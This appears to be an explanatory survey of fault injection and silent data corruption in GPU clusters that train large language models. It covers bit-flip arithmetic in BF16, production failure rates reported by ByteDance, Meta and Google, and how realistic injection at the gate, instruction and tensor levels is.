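# Fault injection for large AI models: realistic failures and the tools still missing

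## What is fault injection, and what can fail in a large AI system?

Fault injection is a way to test a computer system by deliberately causing faults in it, or imitating their effects, and observing the result. The system may correct the problem, stop with an alarm, or carry on and deliver a wrong result. The method is much older than today's AI. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes how engineers had already exposed processors to heavy-ion radiation, forced voltages onto the pins of chips and overwritten memory from software. Engineers used one of these tools to test a computerised railway control system.

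Fault injection has a new use in large AI models. Training one can take tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic) weeks or months, and the run can continue even if one of them produces a wrong number. Engineers call an undetected wrong result silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

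### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard vocabulary. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of the error. The distinction matters because most injection experiments measure how many faults lead to a failure.

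Suppose a manufacturing defect holds one wire in a GPU's multiplier permanently at 1. This defect is the fault. While the wire should carry a 1 anyway, the defect has no effect and the fault is dormant. When the inputs require a 0, the fault becomes active and the multiplier holds a wrong product, which is an error. The multiplier fails once it passes that product on, because its service is to supply correct products.

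The multiplier's failure is an external fault for the program that multiplies whole matrices. It makes the program's running sum wrong, and if the program outputs that sum, the program fails too. The GPU may then send the result to other GPUs training the same model, and all of them adjust the model by a wrong amount. If a user later gets a wrong answer because of this, that answer is a failure of the whole service.

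A fault's effects can disappear at any stage before they cause a failure. For example, a later step may multiply the wrong number by zero, round the difference away, or overwrite the number before anything reads it. Engineers call this masking.

Hardware faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault happens once: a particle from cosmic radiation flips a bit, and the circuit works correctly afterwards. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. Tyagi and colleagues trace permanent GPU faults to defects that escape factory tests, weak structures that give way early in a chip's working life, and wear. Some of these defects hold a wire at 0 or 1 under all conditions. Others only slow a signal down, so that it arrives too late at certain voltages or clock frequencies. The fault is then intermittent: it comes and goes, although the physical defect never leaves.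 (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, for transient hardware faults and hard-to-reproduce software bugs together.)

A fault and the error it causes can last for different lengths of time. A particle strike on a memory cell is over in an instant, but the cell keeps the wrong bit until something overwrites it. A permanent defect in a multiplier may produce wrong results only occasionally.

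### The layers of an AI system

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI system into six layers, with chips at the bottom. The layers are listed here from the top down.

| Layer | What it contains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The interface through which people or other programs use the model | An unreachable service, input in the wrong format, a false answer |
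| Model | The network's design, its training data and its training settings | Wrong labels in the data, an unsuitable learning rate |
| Framework | Software for building and running networks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow | Arrays whose shapes do not match, a data loader that leaks memory until it crashes |
| Toolkit | Libraries between the framework and the devices, such as NVIDIA's CUDA | Threads that read and write the same memory in the wrong order, broken communication between GPUs |
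| Platform | Software that schedules jobs and shares out machines, such as Ray and Spark | Deadlocks, wrong settings, jobs that compete for one GPU |
| Infrastructure | GPUs, networks and whole machines | Flipped bits, a GPU that loses contact with its host, a dead network port |

A failure often appears in a different layer from the fault that caused it. Yu and colleagues describe training jobs that overheated the GPUs and broke the direct links between those GPUs. The fault appeared as a communication failure in the software above.

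At the top of the table, it can be hard to identify the fault, or even to tell whether there was a failure. A model can give a false answer while all the hardware and code work as designed. Avižienis and colleagues allowed for such cases well before language models. They noted that a specification may describe the intended function badly, and that recognising a failure may then take judgment. Their scheme also covers AI agents, which are language models that call other software. If a search tool returns a wrong result, the tool's failure is an external fault for the agent.

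### Training and text generation

A large language model is a long calculation on three kinds of numbers. Weights are the values that training adjusts and the finished model keeps. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes from a particular input. Gradients, which occur only in training, measure how much and in which direction the model's prediction error would change if a given number changed slightly.

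Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model computes activations and predicts text. The program compares the prediction with the real text and expresses the difference as one number, the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradients, and an optimizer uses them to change the weights.

How long the damage from a fault lasts depends partly on the kind of number it hits. Tyagi and colleagues point out that the program uses an activation and then discards it, whereas an error in a weight's gradient goes straight into the weights. But activation errors can also reach the weights, because the backward pass computes gradients from activations. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small models during training. Among faults in the forward pass, the most lasting damage came from those in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine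 how much each word draws on each other word. These faults changed the loss only modestly at first, while faults in several other parts caused larger jumps that then faded.

No single GPU can train a large model in a reasonable time. Meta used 16,000 of them for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work. Data parallelism gives copies of the model different portions of text and averages their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism places successive parts of the model on different GPUs. All three require the GPUs to exchange data constantly, so a wrong number on one GPU can reach the others, and a GPU that stops can delay the whole job.

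A finished model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, separate three stages:

- **Prefill.** The model processes the user's prompt and stores the results in the key-value cache, a working record of the context that all later steps reuse.
- **First token.** From the last token of the prompt and the cache, the model produces the first token of its answer.
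- **Decode.** The model takes the token it has just produced as its next input, produces another, extends the cache and repeats.

A wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token. The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. In Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the first token determined the answer, so faults in later decode steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

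### What one flipped bit does

The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. Many models compute in BF16, a format that stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, which holds the digits. If *s* is the sign bit, *E* the exponent field and *M* the mantissa field, both read as whole numbers, an ordinary BF16 value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *M*/128).

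For 0.75 the fields are *s* = 0, *E* = 126 and *M* = 64, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1.5. Single-bit flips change 0.75 to the following values.

| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 1000001 | 0.75390625 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 1000000 | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 1000000 | about 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
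| Sign bit | 1 01111110 1000000 | −0.75 |

The first flip changes the value by about half a percent. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. Xia and colleagues give the general rule for finite values, with the exponent bits numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the magnitude by 2^(2^*j*), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the magnitude by the same factor.

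The same flip can therefore have opposite effects on different numbers. In 4.0 the highest exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it leaves about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which is practically zero. In 1.0 the flip produces infinity, and in 1.5 it produces NaN ("not a number"), a code that software can easily check for. Small numbers have more zeros among their exponent bits, so more of the possible flips increase their magnitude, which is why Xia and colleagues found small gradients especially vulnerable.

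### An injection campaign

An injection campaign is a planned set of runs with injected faults, which engineers compare with fault-free runs of the same work. It starts with a fault model, a stated assumption about what the fault does, where, when and for how long. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues flip one bit per trial. They flip it in an activation to imitate a fault in a computing circuit, or in a weight to imitate a fault in memory. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) work much closer to the hardware in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They simulate the individual logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU and hold one point in the circuit at 0 or 1.

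The next step is the reference run, often called the golden run, which uses the same input with no fault. It is useful only if the computation is repeatable. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so Huang and colleagues turn the randomness off and always take the token with the highest score.

The engineers then choose where and when to inject the fault. A fault in a circuit that the program never uses stays dormant and doesn't test the program, so Tung and colleagues first removed the injection points that their test inputs could not reach. For one typical test program, this cut the candidates from 6,925 to 1,507. The filter saves a great deal of simulation, but it also raises the percentage of harmful outcomes, because unreachable faults are no longer counted. The engineers also choose how often to inject faults. To get results in a practical time, the experiments in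 *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) used higher fault rates than those reported for large training systems, so they are stress tests.

After each run the engineers sort the outcome. Tung and colleagues use four classes:

- **Hang:** the program runs for more than twice as long as the fault-free run.
- **Detected:** the hardware signals an error.
- **Masked:** the program finishes and its output is identical to the reference.
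- **Silent data corruption:** the program finishes without an alarm and its output differs.

Other tools define these categories differently. *BitIR* (2026), an injector for GPU programs, counts an output as masked if it matches the reference within a tolerance, and it groups crashes and hangs as "failure". A deviation in the last decimal place would be silent corruption under the first scheme but could be masked under BitIR's, so percentages from the two are not directly comparable.

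Training needs another measure, because even two fault-free runs can differ slightly. Xia and colleagues subtract the loss of a clean run from the loss of the faulty run, once at the final step and once at the step where the gap is widest. They divide each result by the largest gap of the same kind between any two clean runs. A ratio above one means that the fault changed the loss by more than the clean runs differed from one another. For one model with 135 million weights, the final losses of the clean runs were within 0.000456 of each other, so the test can detect small effects.

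### Why the choice of faults decides the result

A campaign measures what happens once a fault is there. It cannot measure how often the system will fail in service, and Hsueh and colleagues warned in 1997 that fault injection does not supply figures such as the mean time between failures. If each active fault is a separate event, the missing step is a sum over the kinds of fault:

rate of silent corruption = λ₁*p*₁ + λ₂*p*₂ + …

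Here λ is how often a kind of fault becomes active in real use, and *p* is the share of such faults that end in silent corruption. Injection can estimate *p*, but only records from real machines can supply λ. Researchers who report one overall percentage from a mixture of injected faults are weighting each kind of fault by how often they chose to inject it, instead of by λ.

This is the realism problem, and the BF16 example shows how much a detector's measured success can depend on which bits the injector flips. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at any number above 1,000, and the injector corrupts the value 0.75. If the injector flips each of the 16 bits equally often, the detector catches one flip in sixteen, the one in the highest exponent bit. If the injector flips only mantissa bits, the same detector catches none of the flips, and if it flips only the highest exponent bit, the detector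 catches all of them.

Real experiments show the same dependence. Hsueh and colleagues report that in tests with Ferrari, a software fault injector, detection depended strongly on the type of fault. Faults in the program's own memory had the highest detection rate, mainly because the injector sat inside program loops and injected them repeatedly. In GPUs, the usual single flipped bit seems a poor stand-in for permanent defects. When Tung and colleagues simulated such defects, about half of the corrupted values became zero. Nearly all the rest were ordinary wrong values, and fewer than 40% of those differed from the correct value in only one bit.

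## How do faulty GPUs behave in production?

Most of the public evidence on GPUs that silently corrupt training comes from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, whose engineers and their university partners published two studies in July 2026. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what a detector called AEGIS caught during normal training. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines defective GPUs that ByteDance had removed from its cluster. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a group from Harvard and Amazon trained models on machines already known to be faulty. Google and Meta have also published counts of bad chips and interrupted jobs.

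### How often corruption occurs

AEGIS checks calculations in two stages while a model trains. The first stage runs alongside training and adds little overhead. For a matrix multiplication C = AB, it checks that the row sums of C equal A multiplied by the row sums of B, apart from rounding. For other operations, it relies on the fact that training programs often discard activations to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass. AEGIS compares the original and recomputed results, which are bit-for-bit identical on healthy hardware if the software fixes the order of operations. When the first stage finds a possible error, the second stage confirms the error or rules it out during the GPU's idle time, by repeating the calculation or comparing compact fingerprints of the two results.

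In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of them caused a visible training failure, such as a loss that turned into NaN. In the other 15, the job continued with wrong numbers.

Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. If both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, the average interval between incidents on 10,000 GPUs grew from under six days to more than two weeks. An injector therefore needs a higher rate to imitate a new cluster than to imitate one from which engineers have been removing faulty GPUs for months.

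Meta's training records allow a rough comparison. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six of the 419 to silent corruption. For a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, to numerical problems and silent corruption.

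| Training jobs | Cases counted | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, with AEGIS | 18 confirmed incidents | 35 million | 1.9 million |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 6 interruptions | about 21 million | about 3.5 million |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | 37 interruptions | about 56 million | about 1.5 million |

The GPU-hours for Meta are estimates. The Llama 3 figure assumes 16,000 GPUs running for all 54 days. The other is based on the job's overall rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and assumes eight GPUs per server.

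The three rates are less similar than they look because they count different things. Meta counted interruptions that somebody noticed. Counting only ByteDance's three visible failures lowers its rate to one per 12 million GPU-hours. Meta's engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven hosts, about five per host, whereas AEGIS recorded 1.4 incidents per faulty GPU. The number of incidents a bad machine causes depends heavily on how soon somebody removes it. An injector's designer would do better to set the share of devices that are defective separately from how often each defective device corrupts something.

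Meta (2025) reports about one silent-corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the same estimate for Google, with around 1,000 chips per million silently corrupting data. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven of Google's computing platforms. Mitra and colleagues regard these counts as lower bounds because the tests are not exhaustive.

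Mitra and colleagues also measured how often defective chips produce wrong outputs. They built fine-grained checks into thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of the running time. AI accelerators known to be defective had a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. If one chip in a thousand is defective, this rate implies one wrong output per 1.1 million chip-hours across all chips, which is the same order of magnitude as ByteDance's figure. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the one-in-a-thousand share includes other kinds of chip, and a few very bad chips could push the average rate far above the median used here.

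*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports how often hardware corrupted training steps. Google's Gemini Team trained the model on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and its software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements, about 0.25% of all steps. Of those repeats, 6% revealed real hardware corruption, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. The other 94% were false alarms, so suspicious measurements are a poor way to count hardware faults unless someone repeats the calculation.

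### A permanent defect with occasional errors

Every incident AEGIS confirmed was reproducible on the same GPU. The time between repeats during training ranged from seconds to days. Lei and colleagues conclude that these were lasting hardware faults rather than chance events such as particle strikes. After a diagnostic tool flagged one GPU for a memory fault, they rebooted it and it passed every offline test. A month later, AEGIS detected it corrupting data again, and the tool reported the same fault. Zheng and colleagues add that a defective GPU's error rate typically rises over time.

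A faulty GPU running the same program repeatedly usually gives the right answer. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and the loss diverged in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times. The value they tracked should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰. When the GPU got it wrong, it returned a number close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. They estimate the error rate at 2 × 10⁻⁹ but don't state the denominator. It can't be a rate per repetition, because 920,000 repetitions would then almost certainly have produced no errors. It may be a rate per output value.

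Zheng and colleagues reran the workload that had first raised suspicion and measured the share of runs that gave a wrong result. They used deterministic replay, which means rerunning a computation so that healthy hardware gives exactly the same bits each time. Across the GPUs confirmed as faulty, the share of wrong results ranged from 10⁻⁶ % (one replay in 100 million) to 100%.

This spread is a large part of why testing is hard. If runs are independent and each exposes a defect with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the GPU that failed in one training run out of 50, ten runs would miss the defect about 82% of the time. A tester would need about 300 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing a defect that appears in one replay in 100 million.

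Standard tests miss most defective GPUs. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the hardware diagnostic tools found 30% of them, GPU-Burn, a common stress test, found 20%, and PEPPA-X, a program that searches for inputs likely to expose corruption, found 37.5%. This is partly because error rates are low, and partly because many of these GPUs fail only in particular calculations on particular numbers, which a synthetic test may never run.

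### Which calculations go wrong

Zheng and colleagues recorded where corruption first appeared on each of 23 defective GPUs. They sorted the cases by kernel, which is a program that runs on the GPU and performs one operation. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Kernel where corruption first appeared | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4 |
| Mixture-of-experts kernel (sends each token through a few of many subnetworks) | 4 |
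| FlashAttention (computes attention in one fused operation) | 3 |
| Six others, including normalisation, averaging and scatter (writes values to computed positions) | 2 each |

Of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues list, three failed in matrix multiplication, three in FlashAttention, one in a normalisation step and one in memory. An injector that corrupted only matrix multiplication would miss most of the cases in both lists, even though that operation takes up most of a language model's computing time and is the obvious target.

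Whether a faulty GPU computes correctly can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues took four of the GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication and tested them in six formats. All four computed correctly in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. One failed only in 32-bit arithmetic and another only in 64-bit arithmetic. The remaining two failed in both, and also in 8-bit integers and in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format. The researchers attribute the failures at high precision to larger circuits, which offer more places for a defect. All four GPUs would have passed a test of matrix multiplication in BF16 alone, the format used for much of today's training. But four GPUs are far too few to show how faults divide among formats, and one of Lei and colleagues' machines had a matrix unit that failed on BF16 inputs.

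Some defects cause errors only when the numbers have a certain size. Lei and colleagues took the faulty matrix multiplication from their 920,000 repetitions, scaled its two input matrices up and down, and found errors in some ranges but not in others. Zheng and colleagues ran this kind of test on three GPUs with 32-bit numbers. Two gave wrong results across the whole range, and one did so only within certain bands. The errors also varied widely in size. One GPU was off by less than 0.001, which later steps can easily absorb, while another produced errors in the thousands.

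The wrong values can also form a pattern. Lei and colleagues examined an output matrix with 768 rows and 2,048 columns and found errors at regular intervals in both directions, mostly in groups of four neighbouring values. They suspected a single part of the chip, so they added an instruction to identify which execution unit had computed each wrong value, and found that it was always unit 94. The same inputs gave correct results when run through that unit's vector circuits, so the defect lay in its matrix circuits. Tung and colleagues also found regularly spaced errors when they simulated defects in individual logic gates.

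A single defect in a GPU can corrupt many values at predictable positions, and it can do so again whenever the faulty unit repeats the same work. An injector that corrupts one randomly chosen value cannot reproduce this pattern.

### Memory, wear and manufacturing defects

The two ByteDance studies disagree about whether GPU memory is a source of corruption. GPU memory carries an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair most bit flips. Zheng and colleagues write that this protection rules out memory as a source of the corruption they saw. But Lei and colleagues found a case where a GPU saved a 32-bit value during the forward pass and read it back in the backward pass with one bit changed, and ECC reported no error. If the first digit they print is the sign bit, the flip was in the lowest exponent bit and doubled the value.

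One of the eight machines that Lei and colleagues describe had a memory fault. It is also the only machine whose fault they describe as single-bit flips, the fault that injectors most often imitate. This case shows that ECC does not prevent all memory corruption, but one case is not enough to estimate how common such corruption is. They saw no corruption from communication between GPUs and suggest that the error checks on network links explain this.

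The sources also differ on why GPUs become faulty. According to Zheng and colleagues, 25% of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, 25% in the first two months of service, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. They take this as evidence of cumulative wear rather than manufacturing defects. The GPU vendor's analysis pointed to electrical stress from heavy computing, which gradually changes the resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, some of which cause errors from the start while others worsen with use. They don't expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause, because this worsening usually happens too early.

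This disagreement is partly about terminology. Google calls a factory flaw that starts causing errors after a year of heavy use a manufacturing defect, while ByteDance could count it as wear. The dates also show only when each fault was first detected, and a GPU that errs once in millions of replays may have been defective long before that.

According to both accounts, a GPU can be healthy when a training run starts and become faulty partway through. Ma and colleagues confirmed that this happened to some of their machines, which passed the initial checks but failed them after being used in training. A fault injection campaign misses this case if every fault is present from the first step.

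### When corruption looks like a software bug

Silent corruption often ends in an ordinary error message, far from where the corruption began. Zheng and colleagues describe a crash in a mixture-of-experts model, where the program counts how many tokens each subnetwork will receive and then sorts the tokens into groups of those sizes. A defective GPU corrupted an operation that prepares this sorting. The program crashed several lines later, when it tried to split its data and the sizes didn't match, so the error message pointed to a line of code that was correct. In another case, a GPU miscalculated a remainder that the program used as a position in a table, and the program crashed because that position didn't exist.

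Other cases produce no crash. ByteDance's engineers once restarted a job ten times from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed smooth in the next two, and jumped at different steps in four of the last six. A bug in the code would normally cause a jump at the same step each time, so the variation suggested a hardware fault.

In the cases Zheng and colleagues examined, the faulty GPU's temperature, clock frequency, ECC counts and status registers looked the same as on healthy devices. Engineers therefore tend to search the code first, sometimes for weeks, and consider the hardware only after ruling out everything else. Software bugs can also look like hardware faults. AEGIS once reported a mismatch that occurred because the training program had read invalid input and overwritten memory it should not have touched.

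Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, a replay-based diagnosis system, to separate the two quickly. It splits the cluster into two halves that hold copies of the same model, gives both the same data and compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between groups of GPUs. If one group differs, the job restarts without it. SDCHunter then replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and looks for the first value that differs. This works only if the whole training program is deterministic, so ByteDance fixed the order of additions and of messages between GPUs, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Engineers have identified 40 defective GPUs with SDCHunter, and finding one now takes less than an hour instead of days.

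The evaluation of SDCHunter also allows a rare comparison of real and injected faults. Zheng and colleagues tested several detection methods both on defective GPUs and on faults they injected by changing the inputs or outputs of operations.

| Detection method | Real defective GPUs found | Injected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or the size of the gradients | 25% | 16–17% |
| Checking the optimizer's running averages against calculated limits | 50% | 33% |
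| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but every method scored lower on the injected faults. An engineer relying on injection would have chosen the right method but underestimated how well it works. The 100% for SDCHunter calls for caution, because engineers used SDCHunter itself to identify the defective GPUs.

### Training models on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues studied how real corruption affects a model. They obtained 15 unhealthy nodes, which are servers with several AI accelerators each, that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests. These tests include a short training run with known correct results. The researchers paired each unhealthy node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. They had confirmed that all healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference within a pair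 came from faulty hardware.

Once a GPU produces a wrong number, everything computed from it is also wrong, and nobody can tell new errors from old ones. Ma and colleagues therefore began by comparing the two nodes after every attention block and every feed-forward block (the two main parts of each layer) and overwriting the faulty node's output with the healthy node's. Twelve of the 15 nodes produced errors in this setup. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks were wrong in the forward pass, compared with fewer than one in 100 million on several others. The errors came in bursts separated by long error-free stretches. The relative error never averaged more than 2% on one node, but on another it reached almost ten trillion times the correct value.

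Next they let the errors run through a whole training step before correcting the weights. If *g* is the correct gradient of all the weights and *g*′ the one from the faulty node, the relative damage is

‖*g*′ − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖,

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The highest value at any step on any node was 5.1%. Large errors in individual values thus had a modest effect on the direction of training, at least in one step.

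Finally, Ma and colleagues trained a model of about eight billion weights for 2,500 steps without correcting any errors. The loss curves were almost identical to those of the healthy node, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One node matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps before drifting. Most nodes drifted at a similar speed, although some made errors far more often than others. They conclude that corruption mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that further training then widens the gap. If so, drift alone does not show that the model got worse.

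The fine-tuning experiments support this, with one exception. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one of them, CosmosQA, most of the models from faulty nodes gave a different answer from the healthy model on at most 6.2% of the questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy node changed 6.7% of the answers. But on one faulty node the loss jumped near the end of training, and that model got every question wrong, while the healthy model got 90.8% right. An average over the 15 nodes would badly understate this risk, because the other 14 models were fine.

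It is unclear how well these results apply to large clusters. The experiments ran the whole model on faulty hardware, whereas in a large cluster one bad GPU is among thousands of good ones, so the experiments should exaggerate the effect. They may also understate it in other ways, because the runs were short and frequent comparison slowed the accelerators down, which seems to have made errors rarer. Ma and colleagues saw no jump in the loss when they trained from scratch, but Lei and colleagues show a job on around 10,000 GPUs in which a single incident sharply increased both the loss and the gradients.

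### Which faults the records miss

These figures include only detected defects. AEGIS checks the model's main operations, some of them only occasionally to save time. ByteDance's engineers found one more faulty GPU by other means, after it had corrupted a part of the program that AEGIS doesn't check. Another GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but the offline tools never reproduced a fault. Defects that cause very rare or very small errors are the least likely to be counted.

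Screening removes the defects that are easiest to find. When Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known corruption, the tests caught two, whereas an earlier ByteDance report had put the success rate of such tests at about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that all eight machines had passed strict tests before entering the training cluster, which had already filtered out the easy defects. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, could only study Amazon nodes that had failed a test, so their sample is biased toward defects that tests catch. An injector meant to evaluate factory tests should therefore imitate defects of every kind, while one meant to evaluate a detector for live training should concentrate on those that factory tests miss.

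The concentration on one company is harder to correct for. The two ByteDance studies share several authors, and the same GPUs may appear in both, so their counts can't be added together. Neither study names the GPU model. The kernels where corruption first appeared also reflect which models ByteDance was training. A company that trained no mixture-of-experts models would not have seen four of the 23 cases in the same form.

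More data like this is hard to get, because companies have good reason to remove faulty hardware quickly. At Google, fewer than 10% of defective chips go back to the vendor for detailed analysis, and engineers choose the ones that look worth studying. Mitra and colleagues report that the vendor still could not reproduce the problem in 36% of cases, and another 7% of the chips were damaged in transit. Unhealthy nodes are also rare, because manufacturers and data centres filter out most bad components. Ma and colleagues had their 15 only on loan, and the provider was already repairing them to put them back into service.

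## How closely do injected bit flips resemble real hardware corruption?

Few researchers can get a defective GPU, so most simulate faults instead. They can inject a fault at several levels, from the logic gates of a simulated chip up to the arrays of numbers inside the model. At levels close to the circuit, a simulation computes the wrong values that a fault produces. At higher levels, researchers have to assume those values, and they usually assume that one randomly chosen bit flips.

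### The levels of injection

| Level | What the injector changes | What it runs on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate or circuit | A wire or logic gate | A simulation of the circuit | Whole models, because it is too slow |
| Microarchitecture | A bit in a register, cache or similar part | A cycle-by-cycle simulation of the chip's main parts | Most faults inside arithmetic circuits |
| Instruction | The result of a machine instruction | A real GPU | Faults in schedulers and other parts that programs cannot reach |
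| Tensor | A weight or activation | A real GPU, through software such as PyTorch | Crashes, and the way hardware spreads an error |

Injecting faults at lower levels takes far more computing time. Chang, Lym and colleagues (2018) report in *Evaluating and Accelerating High-Fidelity Error Injection for HPC* that gate-level simulation of the entire hardware is seven orders of magnitude slower than injection into a running application. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* that low-level tests of one matrix multiplication would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

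Microarchitecture simulators leave out the individual gates, but they are still slow. In *GPU Reliability Assessment*, by Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), injections at the microarchitecture level took 1,258 machine-days, compared with 10 at the instruction level. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* that these simulators also lag behind the newest GPUs, because manufacturers don't publish their internal designs.

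Instruction-level injectors run on a real GPU instead of a simulator. NVIDIA's NVBitFI inserts code after a chosen machine instruction to change the result that the instruction wrote to a register, one of the chip's small, fast storage slots. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues, 2022) lists the tool's four options for transient faults: flip one bit, flip two neighbouring bits, write a random value or write zero. The paper also extends the tool to permanent faults by holding one bit of a register at 0 or 1 throughout the program. *BitIR* injects faults into the compiler's intermediate code, a step above machine instructions, so users can target matching points on GPUs from different vendors. Tensor-level tools such as PyTorchFI change the model's arrays of numbers directly and require no knowledge of the chip.

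The level at which faults are injected can change which of two programs looks more vulnerable. Yang and colleagues ranked eleven programs by vulnerability at the instruction level and again at the microarchitecture level. The rankings disagreed on the order of 42% of the 55 pairs, while two random rankings would disagree on about half. Both sets of experiments used single bit flips, so the disagreement comes from where the flips landed. The hardware simulation accounts for storage that the program isn't using, whereas NVBitFI, the instruction-level tool, always hits a value that an instruction has just produced. For LUD, a linear-algebra program, 74% of the instruction-level faults silently corrupted the output but hardly any of the simulated hardware faults did, so an engineer who trusted the instruction-level figure would spend effort protecting a program that barely needs it.

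In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of protecting image classifiers against permanent faults. They found a similar reversal, with the ranking of the three changing completely between instruction-level and tensor-level injection. Tensor-level injection never crashed a program, but up to 47.5% of the register faults injected at the instruction level caused a crash or hang, mainly because the program tried to use an illegal memory address. The tensor-level runs took about 3 hours and the instruction-level runs about 96, although on different machines.

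Researchers can also combine levels. Chang, Lym and colleagues run a program on an ordinary processor until it reaches a chosen instruction, then pass that instruction's inputs to a gate-level simulation of the one arithmetic circuit it uses. The simulation injects faults until one changes the result, and the program continues with that wrong result. *Hamartia*, which describes such an injector, reports that discarding faults with a known outcome avoids 62% of program runs on average. With this method, programs run only 3 to 10 times slower than normal. The method covers arithmetic circuits but not the processor's control logic.

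### Why a single flipped bit became the usual assumption

The practice of injecting single-bit flips comes from research on radiation. A particle that strikes a memory cell usually changes one bit. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (2021), Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues expected only about 2% of upsets in a GPU's registers to change several bits of the same word. Yang and colleagues add that when a strike changes several bits, they lie close together, so it can't hit two separate structures or threads at once. They therefore expect multi-bit flips to give results similar to those of single-bit flips. Single-bit flips are also convenient to inject, because the injector needs only a place, a time and a bit number, without confidential details of the chip's design.

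The single-bit-flip model also has some experimental support. When Chang, Lym and colleagues simulated particle strikes inside arithmetic circuits, 78% of the errors that reached a circuit's output changed a single bit. They then tested nine scientific programs with these gate-level errors and with random single flips. The differences in results were statistically significant, but too small to matter for estimating how much time a program loses by restarting from checkpoints or how accurate the combined result of many runs is.

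The assumption fails when researchers want to know what a particular error does in a system with hardware error detectors. For example, a parity bit, one of the simplest detectors, records whether a word contains an odd or even number of 1s, so it detects every single flip. Testing it only with single flips would show perfect detection, even though it misses every double flip.

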